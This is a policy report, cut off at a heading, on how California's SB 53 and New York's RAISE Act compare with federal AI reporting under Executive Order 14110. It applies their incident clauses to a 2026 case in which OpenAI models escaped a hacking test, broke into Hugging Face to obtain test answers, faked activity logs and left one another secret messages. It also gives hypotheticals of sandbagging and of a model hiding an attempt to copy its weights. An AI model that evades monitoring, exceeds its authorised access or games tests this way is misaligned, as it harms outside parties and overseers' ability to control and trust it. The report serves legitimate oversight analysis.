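# California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as substitutes for federal AI reporting

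## What federal reporting required and which state laws followed

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act require companies that develop the most powerful AI models to publish how they handle severe risks and to report some failures and risk assessments to state offices. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

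Congress has enacted no comparable duty. For about a year, the federal government collected reports under an executive order that President Donald Trump revoked on the first day of his second term. Whether the state laws can replace that order depends largely on federal visibility, meaning what US federal officials know about the capabilities, risks and failures of the most advanced AI models, and how soon they know it. Even an excellent report held by a state office may give federal officials no such visibility.

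### Reports to the Commerce Department under Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Most of it set tasks for federal agencies, but Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports, within 90 days and then on an ongoing basis, from any company developing or showing an intent to develop a potential "dual-use foundation model". The order defined such a model as a broadly trained one with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software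 flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception.

A covered developer had to tell Commerce about any training under way or planned, and about the physical and digital security around it. It had to disclose who owned and held its models' weights and how it protected them. Weights are the learned numbers that determine a model's outputs, so anyone who copies them has the model. The developer also had to report the results of red-teaming, tests in which people act as adversaries and try to elicit dangerous behavior from a model. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Separately, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing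 cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power, whether or not they trained models on it.

The order left the final thresholds to the Secretary and supplied interim ones. A model was reportable if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. A cluster was reportable if its machines sat in one data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that theoretical speed, a cluster would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters run well below their maximum, so a few weeks is more realistic. Officials could therefore have used the cluster reports to identify, before any training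 began, who was able to train a reportable model.

The authority to require this reporting came from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute that lets the president compel companies to supply information for studies of the industries behind national defense. That focus on defense industries shaped the collection. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), Commerce first said it needed the data to learn whether defense manufacturers could obtain and rely on advanced models, and only later raised the danger that foreign adversaries or non-state actors would use such models to develop weapons. The statute also forbids publishing the information companies supply unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense.

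### One survey, a draft rule and the repeal

Commerce collected reports at least once. Its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. By September the department had received initial responses from major AI developers and providers of computing power, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini in *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025) that little was publicly known about how these confidential exchanges worked in practice. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether officials learned anything from the survey that the companies had not already published.

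The proposed rule, dated 11 September 2024, would have made the survey recurring. Every quarter, a company would email the bureau if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would reply with questions on the subjects listed in the order and on any other safety information or national security concerns. The company would have 30 days to answer, and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. After its covered activity stopped, the company would confirm this each quarter for seven quarters.

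The proposal also changed the test for clusters, raising the network speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the condition that the machines share one data center. It planned a separate survey for biological models. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that reporting would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. It also said the threshold for models was above "all or virtually all models in use" at the time.

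The six months' notice of planned training was the most valuable part of the draft for federal visibility, because officials would have known where to look before a more capable model existed. But the draft would have been a poor way to alert officials to urgent developments. A company that decided on 16 April to start a run at once would not have had to report it until 15 July, and could have waited until mid-August to send the details. The draft also did not require companies to give prompt notice when a model did something dangerous or unexpected.

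Commerce never issued a final rule. Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's order, which the 2024 Republican platform called "dangerous", and he rescinded it on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The rescission halted both the proposed rulemaking and the requirement to submit safety test results, the privacy association IAPP reported in *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*. Three days later, Trump issued a second order requiring agencies to review their actions under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy. Agencies that could not do so immediately had to grant all available exemptions in the meantime, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *United States: AI tug-of-war*.

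The developers' reports were supposed to continue but did not after the repeal. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, told the Inquirer that the order's work was complete whether or not Trump rescinded it, which was true of the studies and recommendations that agencies had already delivered. The federal system that the states might replace was modest in practice, consisting of one confirmed survey and a draft schedule for more. Federal arrangements since then, including access to some models before release, are voluntary.

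### How California and New York legislated

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He signed a less strict bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025 (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, but only after legislators had agreed to rewrite it. City & State (2025) reported that her first proposal copied SB 53 almost word for word, and the deal kept the California text as its base but added a few stricter provisions. Legislators introduced the rewrite, bill S8828, on 6 January 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

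S8828, as published by the New York State Senate, repeals the December version of the law and replaces it with a new article. It also moves the start date from 90 days after signature to 1 January 2027. The maximum penalties fell to a tenth of their former level, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Accounts of the law written before these changes may describe provisions that no longer exist.

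### Who the state laws cover

New York borrowed so heavily that the core definitions match almost word for word. The full text of SB 53 is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online collection of AI laws. The law defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. That threshold comes from the executive order, which, according to the think tank CSIS in *Toward a Federal Framework*, inspired the high training thresholds in US bills. Both state laws count operations from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications as well as the original training run, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by dividing training into stages.

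A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

The executive order covered some companies and models that these definitions exclude. A company that has only planned its first large training run is not yet a frontier developer. The owner of a computing cluster has no obligations under the state laws unless it also trains frontier models. Specialized biological models will usually be too small and too narrow in purpose to count as frontier models.

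The revenue test leaves another gap. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue can train a frontier model and only have to report incidents and publish basic facts about each release. Even those duties have weak legal backing, because the main penalty clauses of both laws apply only to large frontier developers.

The RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state. SB 53 has no express geographic limit, and the law firm Morrison Foerster thinks it may apply beyond California.

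A threshold counted in operations can also become outdated, because developers may learn to get more capability from less computing. The Commerce Department could have revised the federal threshold on its own. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, with its first assessment due by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them.

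### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the duties in both laws depend on one term. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the way a developer builds, stores, uses or releases a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident in which more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or in which property damage and losses exceed $1 billion. The model must also be doing one of the following in that incident:

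- helping someone, at the level of an expert, to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Both laws exclude information from a model if the information is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. They also exclude lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A separate clause excludes any loss in the value of equity, so a stock market crash of any size is not property damage.

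Because the definition requires a "single incident," a model that assists in thousands of unconnected frauds would not meet it, whatever the total loss. On a plain reading, the cyberattack clause also excludes cases where a criminal group uses a model to find software flaws and then directs the attack itself, because humans are supervising. Under the executive order, by contrast, a model could qualify by enabling powerful offensive cyber operations, whether or not humans supervised them. If the next jump in capability is in hacking, that difference could decide whether a developer has anything to report.

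### The channels each law creates

Both laws require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, which are four listed kinds of serious event. Reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days in California, and to a new office in the Department of Financial Services (the DFS office) within 72 hours in New York. Large frontier developers must also send these offices a confidential summary, normally every quarter, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models inside the company (the internal-use summary).

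A large frontier developer must also publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and must follow it. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model, and large frontier developers must include summaries of their risk assessments.

Of the two laws, only SB 53 protects whistleblowers. It bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing employees responsible for managing these risks who report dangers or violations to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. New York requires one filing that California does not, a statement of each large developer's ownership and contact persons, but the statement does not cover the models. Illinois has since approved a similar bill, SB 315.

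| Information | Executive Order 14110 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned training runs | Report to Commerce | No duty | No duty |
| Security of model weights | Report to Commerce | Practices described in public framework | Practices described in public framework |
| Safety test results | Report to Commerce | Public summary at release; confidential summary for internal use | Public summary at release; confidential summary for internal use |
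| Large computing clusters | Report to Commerce | No duty | No duty |
| Critical safety incidents | No specific duty | Report to Cal OES within 15 days | Report to DFS office within 72 hours |
| Employee disclosures | No provision | Protected | No provision |

The state laws add incident reports with a deadline and, in California, protections for employees, neither of which the federal order included. But they provide less advance warning, because neither law requires a company to tell anyone what it intends to train next. Both legislatures justified incident reporting partly by the possibility that "advanced capabilities emerge in frontier artificial intelligence models" and threaten the public, yet only an incident, a risk assessment or a release triggers the duties they wrote.

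### Six questions for any reporting channel

News of a dangerous model can get lost at several points between the engineer who notices something and the federal official who could act on it. The same questions apply to an incident report, a confidential summary, a published document and an employee's disclosure:

1. Does it cover the event, including a new capability that has not yet harmed anyone?
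2. How soon does the report arrive, and from what moment does the clock run?
3. In what detail does the developer have to describe what happened or what it found?
4. Who reads it, and do they have the expertise to understand it?
5. Does it reach federal officials, and is anyone obliged to send it to them?
6. Will it survive legal challenge, including a claim that federal law displaces it?

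## What makes an incident reportable, and by when

California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same words. A frontier developer must report any of four events involving one of its frontier models:

1. unauthorized access to the model's weights, or unauthorized alteration or copying of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
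3. loss of control of the model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. deception by the model, aimed at subverting its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under the first three clauses, a developer has nothing to report until harm has occurred. Only the deception clause can require a report before then, so any early warning from incident reports would come mostly from that clause.

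### Stolen or altered weights

The weights clause covers a hacker who copies a model, an employee who secretly alters one and an intruder who only gains access. One minor injury is enough to make the incident reportable. If no one is injured, the developer has no duty to report, even if a foreign government stole the model.

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 covered theft or tampering that could lead to safety risks, but a late edit on 5 September added the injury condition, limiting the duty to cases of injury or death, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*. The newspaper asked the office of State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, why the late amendments were made and got no answer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a legislative analysis dated 11 September, lists the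 change among several that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns".

Theft matters even before anyone is hurt, according to Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill. He told the San Francisco Public Press that a stolen model probably keeps some of its safeguards at first, but a thief with full control of the weights can train them away. An injury might then follow months later in another country. A developer can monitor how customers use a model on its own servers but not how a thief uses a stolen copy, so it may never learn that the theft has become reportable.

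### Harm on a catastrophic scale

The second clause depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, with its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Neither legislature specified how much harm has to occur before such a risk has "materialized". The more natural reading is that the harm must reach the full threshold, though one could argue that a failed chemical attack that kills ten people is a partial materialization. California officials seem to share the first reading. At a joint hearing in August 2026, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan counted the 50 people and the billion dollars among the thresholds for a report. Jonathan Snow, the Cal OES deputy director who was testifying, did not dispute this and said his office was still evaluating the thresholds.

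The legislature broadened this part of the bill over time. An earlier draft set the threshold at 100 deaths, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

This is also the only clause that counts property damage. If a model escapes its developer's control and destroys $900 million worth of data but injures nobody, the damage is too small to qualify under this clause, and the loss-of-control clause doesn't cover property damage.

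The definition of catastrophic risk covers only "foreseeable" risks, so read literally, it excludes harm from an ability that nobody could have anticipated. A developer is unlikely to make that argument after 50 deaths, but the wording fits poorly with concern about sudden advances.

Officials would hear of most such disasters from the news anyway, but without the report they might not know that a frontier model contributed.

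### Loss of control

Neither law defines loss of control. John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, told the August hearing that the term has both technical and legal meanings. He said that whether it applies depends on several factors, including whether the model was pursuing its assigned objective and whether humans could contain its actions. Under that approach, a developer could argue that a model that did something alarming while pursuing its assigned task was never out of control.

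One bodily injury is enough to meet the harm threshold. Bauer-Kahan said instead at the hearing that loss of control would have to foreseeably lead to 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Those figures come from the definition of catastrophic risk, not this clause.

The requirement that the injury be physical is harder to meet. AI models mostly act on computers, where they can do a great deal without physically hurting anyone. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, with no reported injuries.

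### Deception of the developer

The deception clause can apply even if there is no victim or damage, and whether or not the developer has released the model. It has several conditions, and an event must meet all of them.

The model must deceive its own developer. Lying to a customer, or hiding its actions from monitoring software a customer has installed, does not meet this condition.

The deception must also serve to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. A model that invents a source to please an engineer deceives the developer but does not evade supervision. Whether a failed attempt counts is unclear, because "to subvert" can describe either an aim or a result. Counting failed attempts makes more sense, since a developer can only report deception it has detected.

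The exception for evaluations covers tests in which developers deliberately tempt a model to deceive them. Requiring developers to report every deception that results would punish the companies that test most. But the exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". If a model falsifies its logs during a test of its hacking or programming skill, the developer was not trying to elicit deception, so on a plain reading the exception does not apply. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, has described SB 53's duty as limited to incidents outside an evaluation, which makes the exception sound wider than it is.

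Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". This is the most difficult condition to apply, because neither law supplies a baseline. A developer could measure the increase against the previous model, its last risk assessment or what it believed the day before. In each case, it must estimate how much the likelihood of mass harm has changed, even though harm of that kind may never have happened. Two honest engineers could disagree about the same log. The developer decides whether to report, and if it decides not to, the state has no routine way to learn that it considered reporting.

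### Why a new capability does not trigger a report

None of the four clauses covers a capability by itself. If a developer discovered that its newest model could design a pathogen or take over a power grid, the discovery would not be a critical safety incident in either state.

This fits poorly with the legislatures' stated concern about the emergence of advanced capabilities. California's legislature wrote in SB 53's findings (reproduced by AGORA) that timely incident reports would let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" if such capabilities emerged. New York's legislature claimed only that the government could "monitor effectively", according to the State Senate's bill text. Findings can help a court interpret an unclear clause, but they do not create a duty to report.

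Other official descriptions have been broader than the law. The Governor of California announced a mechanism for reporting "potential critical safety incidents". A press release from Wiener listed threats from model-enabled weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of model control as examples of what companies must report, without mentioning injury. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the mechanism was meant to catch potential harms before they become catastrophes. Under the enacted text, a weapons threat that the developer discovers before it causes harm is not reportable unless the model also deceived the developer.

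Earlier drafts of SB 53 had a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities". According to the same analysis, legislators folded it into the definition of catastrophic risk while narrowing the bill. Developers still have to consider capabilities in their risk assessments, and some of that work reaches the states through internal-use summaries and transparency reports. But those documents are due on a schedule or with a product release, so discovering a dangerous capability does not by itself require a prompt report.

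### Three deadlines

In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of "discovering" it. The statute does not specify how sure the developer must be of an incident to have discovered it.

New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has occurred. The earlier of the two must govern, or the reference to reasonable belief would have no effect. The test is partly objective because the period runs from learning the facts, so a company cannot extend the deadline by delaying its own determination.

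Governor Kathy Hochul wanted California's version. She first proposed giving companies 15 days to report, and only requiring a report once an incident had definitely taken place, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators won back the 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief test, but gave up a provision in their bill that would have required companies to report when they believed a threat was imminent.

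Both states also require a developer to disclose an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must tell an authority appropriate to the nature of the incident, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. That could be the FBI, so this is the only reporting deadline under which a developer might inform a federal agency directly. But the developer could also comply by telling a local police department, without informing any federal official or the state's AI office. At least in California, the developer must still report the incident to Cal OES within 15 days, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

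The 24-hour rule applies only if there is already a critical safety incident. Suppose a thief copies a model's weights and announces an attack for the following morning. The danger is imminent, but nobody has been injured, so the theft is not yet an incident. The committee's analysis gave an example in which a developer must alert law enforcement after discovering that a model had helped develop a bioweapon. The enacted text does not clearly support that example unless the weapon has already caused harm. A responsible company would call the police in either case, but these provisions would not require it to.

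The deadlines for the same event can be far apart. For example, a developer subject to both laws might form a reasonable belief on 3 March 2027 that an incident has occurred, but not be certain until 10 March.

| Report | When the clock starts | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| New York, to the DFS office | Reasonable belief, 3 March | 6 March |
| California, to Cal OES, if belief counts as discovery | 3 March | 18 March |
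| California, to Cal OES, if discovery requires certainty | 10 March | 25 March |
| Either state, imminent danger, if belief counts as discovery | 3 March | 4 March |
| Either state, imminent danger, if discovery requires certainty | 10 March | 11 March |

Under the stricter reading of "discovery", Cal OES could learn of the incident 19 days after the DFS office. The 24-hour rule also depends on discovery in both states, so a company that counts an incident as discovered only once it is certain might not have to make its emergency disclosure until 11 March, five days after its ordinary New York report.

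From January 2027, developers subject to both laws will probably report to both states by New York's deadline, since they will have little reason to delay one report after writing the other. But SB 53 does not require them to report to California early.

In a joint letter reproduced in the committee's analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association objected even to the longer deadline of 15 days. They argued that a company may not know all the facts by then and should have flexibility to investigate. Both laws partly address this concern by letting a developer amend its report when it learns more. Amending is optional, so under these provisions a developer that reports one injury and later learns of thirty does not have to update its report.

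### What a report must contain

Each state's reporting mechanism must collect four items:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short and plain statement describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

A few sentences could satisfy this list. The developer does not have to name the model, explain the cause, estimate how many people remain at risk, describe its response or say whether it has told anyone in the federal government. The committee's analysis called the third item a "detailed description", but the legislature enacted the words "short and plain".

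The second item may be the most informative. To explain why an act of deception qualifies, for example, a developer would have to say why it thinks catastrophic risk has increased, probably including something about what the model can do. The last item matters because a model used only inside the company may be more capable than anything on the market.

An official who wanted more information would have to ask for it, and neither state's incident-reporting provisions set a deadline for answering follow-up questions, as the Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule did. New York's DFS office may consider requiring further information after an incident, but it would need additional rules to do so.

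### Four invented events

If someone steals a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the developer does not have to report the theft to either state. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required a report. If someone later injures a person using the stolen copy, the theft becomes a critical safety incident, and each state's reporting period starts when the developer finds out.

**A sudden leap in a model's test scores during training** doesn't trigger any reporting clause, even if the scores cross a danger threshold in the developer's own published framework. But if the leap reveals that the model had been failing earlier tests on purpose, the deception clause might apply, because the model had concealed its skill from its developer during evaluations.

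**A model deceives its monitors during ordinary work inside the company.** Suppose a model writing code for the developer's engineers alters its own activity log. The target is the developer, the altered log defeats monitoring, and no evaluation is under way, so only the risk condition is in doubt. Few engineers would see a connection to mass harm if the model was hiding a tedious check it had skipped, but the developer should report the incident if the model was hiding an attempt to copy its weights to an outside server. Many real cases will be less clear.

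**Criminals use a model in an attack that injures people.** A gang has a model write malicious software, then directs an attack that shuts down a hospital's computers and injures twelve patients. The developer has nothing to report. The gang used an ordinary account, so nobody accessed the weights, and the model did what its users wanted, so nobody lost control of it. Twelve injuries are too few for a catastrophic risk to have materialized. Even sixty serious injuries would probably not be reportable, because humans supervised the cyberattack. If the gang had run the same attack with stolen weights, a single injured patient could have made it reportable.

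### The argument over a narrow trigger

Supporters of the narrow definition want companies to know in advance what they must report. In a statement in the committee's analysis, Wiener described the reportable incidents as "carefully defined". Hochul raised a similar objection to New York's original bill, writing in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". An injury is easier to establish than a rise in risk, and a company that faces a large fine for failing to report has reason to want a clear rule.

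Models behave strangely all the time, and companies face constant attempts to break into their systems. If every such event were reportable, cautious lawyers would report everything, and a small state office would struggle to pick out the few reports that mattered. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the legislature did not mean SB 53 to cover every hack or breach that involves an AI developer. Each report also takes staff time during an emergency and puts sensitive details in one more place where an intruder might find them.

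Critics answer that a report of harm comes too late to prevent it. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, told the San Francisco Public Press that the theft of a model's weights should alarm the authorities at once, because it makes later injuries possible. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan said that the law leaves "gaping holes" in what the state can learn about very serious cyberattacks that cause less than a billion dollars in damage.

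A second objection is that incident reporting will generate little evidence, because incidents that meet the present definition ought to be extremely rare. Woodside has described the law's transparency requirements as "evidence-generating policy", meaning that legislators should learn from them which further rules are worth having. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, likewise treats producing evidence as SB 53's main purpose, and concludes that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

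The worry about trivial reports is a good reason not to require companies to report every odd behavior, but a much weaker reason to make the theft of model weights reportable only if it leads to injury. Few companies train frontier models, and the theft of one should be rare and easy to recognize. Reporting it would take little effort, and the government would learn that someone else now has the model.

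New York's original bill took a middle course. An event was reportable if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", and the listed events included the theft or escape of a model and a model acting without a user's request. A spokesperson for State Senator Andrew Gounardes, the bill's author, said this could include events that had not yet led to harm. The deception clause in the current laws has a similar test and the same weakness, because the developer has to judge the risk.

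A legislature could also require a report whenever a model crosses a danger threshold in the developer's own framework. That would cover the leap in test scores and produce few trivial reports. But developers write those thresholds, and the reporting duty would give them a reason to set them high or word them vaguely.

California's law has no built-in process for changing which incidents must be reported. The Department of Technology's annual review covers the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but not the definition of critical safety incident. In August 2026 OpenAI, which the law regulates, said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on several AI safety measures, including expanded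 incident reporting, by 16 November (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Bills passed in California ordinarily take effect the following January, so a broader definition could be more than a year away unless the bill includes an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote.

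## The 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face breach as a test of the reporting trigger

In July 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident". SB 53 had been in force for six months, and a California official concluded that the law did not require a report. He was almost certainly right under three of the four clauses that define a critical safety incident, but the answer is less clear under the fourth, which covers deception.

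### Who knew what, and when

According to OpenAI (2026), it was internally testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards off to measure their full ability. The test included the already released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. The models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

The models carried out about 17,600 hacking actions on the internet between 9 and 13 July, according to a Politico article quoted in the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. The company blamed an autonomous AI system but did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI publicly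 identified its own models as the source on 21 July.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. OpenAI's statement says its own security team discovered the activity. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, says that by OpenAI's own account, it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Perhaps OpenAI's staff saw something odd but didn't yet know what it was. The difference could matter legally because California's reporting period starts at discovery.

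An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. KQED does not name those authorities or give dates, so its account does not show whether any federal agency learned of the breach before the public did. Mission Local reported that members of Congress later demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail".

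### The August hearing

Two California Assembly committees held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, the Cal OES deputy director, told them that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the thresholds when the law passed. She added, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

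Her doubt is hard to resolve for incident reports, because if no event meets the definition, neither a company that would obey the law nor one that would ignore it will file a report.

Cal OES later told Mission Local that the legislature did not mean SB 53 to cover every hack. That is a fair description of the law, but it doesn't settle this case. The incident differs from an ordinary data breach, such as a criminal stealing customer records from an AI company, because the company's own models attacked someone else.

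The background paper for the hearing said developers must report incidents resulting in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It left out the deception clause, the only one that might have required OpenAI to report to the state.

### The four clauses applied

There is no public evidence that anyone stole or altered OpenAI's model weights, or that the breach injured anyone, so the weights clause does not appear to apply.

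The breach resembled the events in the definition of catastrophic risk, because the models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the known harm was far below the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in losses, so the second clause does not apply either.

Loss of control is the most natural description of what happened. According to the attorney general's complaint, OpenAI had admitted to his office by November that it had lost control of its agents (models set up to carry out tasks on their own) more than 80 times during testing. Even an admitted loss of control is not reportable unless someone dies or is physically hurt.

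The deception clause can apply even if no one is harmed. According to Mission Local, the research nonprofit METR reported in late August that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Faked logs mislead the people who use them to monitor the agents, which weakens that monitoring. Whether OpenAI had to report the faked logs depends on whether the exception for evaluations applies and whether the condition about increased risk is met.

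### Whether the exception for evaluations applies

California's SB 53 excludes only deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI described its test as an effort to quantify the models' cyber capabilities, but KQED wrote that the law "expressly excludes" this kind of evaluation.

On an ordinary reading, the exception does not apply. OpenAI could answer that a test of hacking invites concealment because hackers cover their tracks. That argument would be persuasive if the models had hidden only from the simulated targets they were supposed to attack, but it is much weaker for records that OpenAI needed to supervise its own experiment.

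The remaining requirement is that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Models that attack a real company without being instructed to, and falsify the record of what they did, have arguably moved closer to the autonomous cyberattacks in the definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI wrote that the incident implied its models' "theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings".

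On the other hand, the deception itself has to demonstrate the added risk. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal, and stealing test answers is weak evidence of a risk that 50 people will be killed. Competent lawyers could argue either that the incident had to be reported or that it didn't, which is a serious weakness in the only clause that can require a report before anyone is hurt.

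Snow testified before METR published its findings, so his statement doesn't show how Cal OES would treat the faked logs. If the logs did qualify as a reportable incident, and if OpenAI had discovered them by 21 July, its report was due by 5 August.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act has an identical definition, so if it had been in force, only the deadline would have been different. On the same assumptions, OpenAI would have had to report by 24 July, or earlier if it had already learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. The unreleased prototype would also have needed some connection to New York for the act to apply.

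New York's original bill was more likely to cover the breach because it listed a model acting without a user's request as a reportable event.

European law may already go further. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the EU's AI Act, although future incidents may not be.

### More incidents

The day before OpenAI identified its models as the Hugging Face attackers, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped a test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, KQED reported. Anthropic then searched its past tests. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems, according to the California Assembly's background paper. Meta also disclosed that its models had entered outside companies' systems.

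Another case came out through the press in early September, when Reuters tied OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, two months before the Hugging Face breach. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover this incident or the ones that Anthropic and Meta disclosed.

Further examples appear in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four advocacy groups against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Citing news reports, the complaint lists unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database, an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. According to the complaint, several companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of such events. This is one side's account, and the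 larger figures may include many trivial cases.

Even so, these incidents weaken the argument that events short of mass harm are too rare or too minor to be worth reporting. They also show that finding such events depends largely on a company's willingness to look. Anthropic found its three incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure led it to check. A reporting duty that starts at discovery gives developers no reason to search old logs and some reason to avoid searching them.

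### What the outside review could not examine

OpenAI allowed two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the models' behavior. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI restricted the review to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but that what OpenAI knew and when remained an open question. That is the main question for a state office deciding whether a company reported on time.

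A wider definition of an incident would not answer it either. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence a developer must keep.

### The attorney general's investigation and lawsuit

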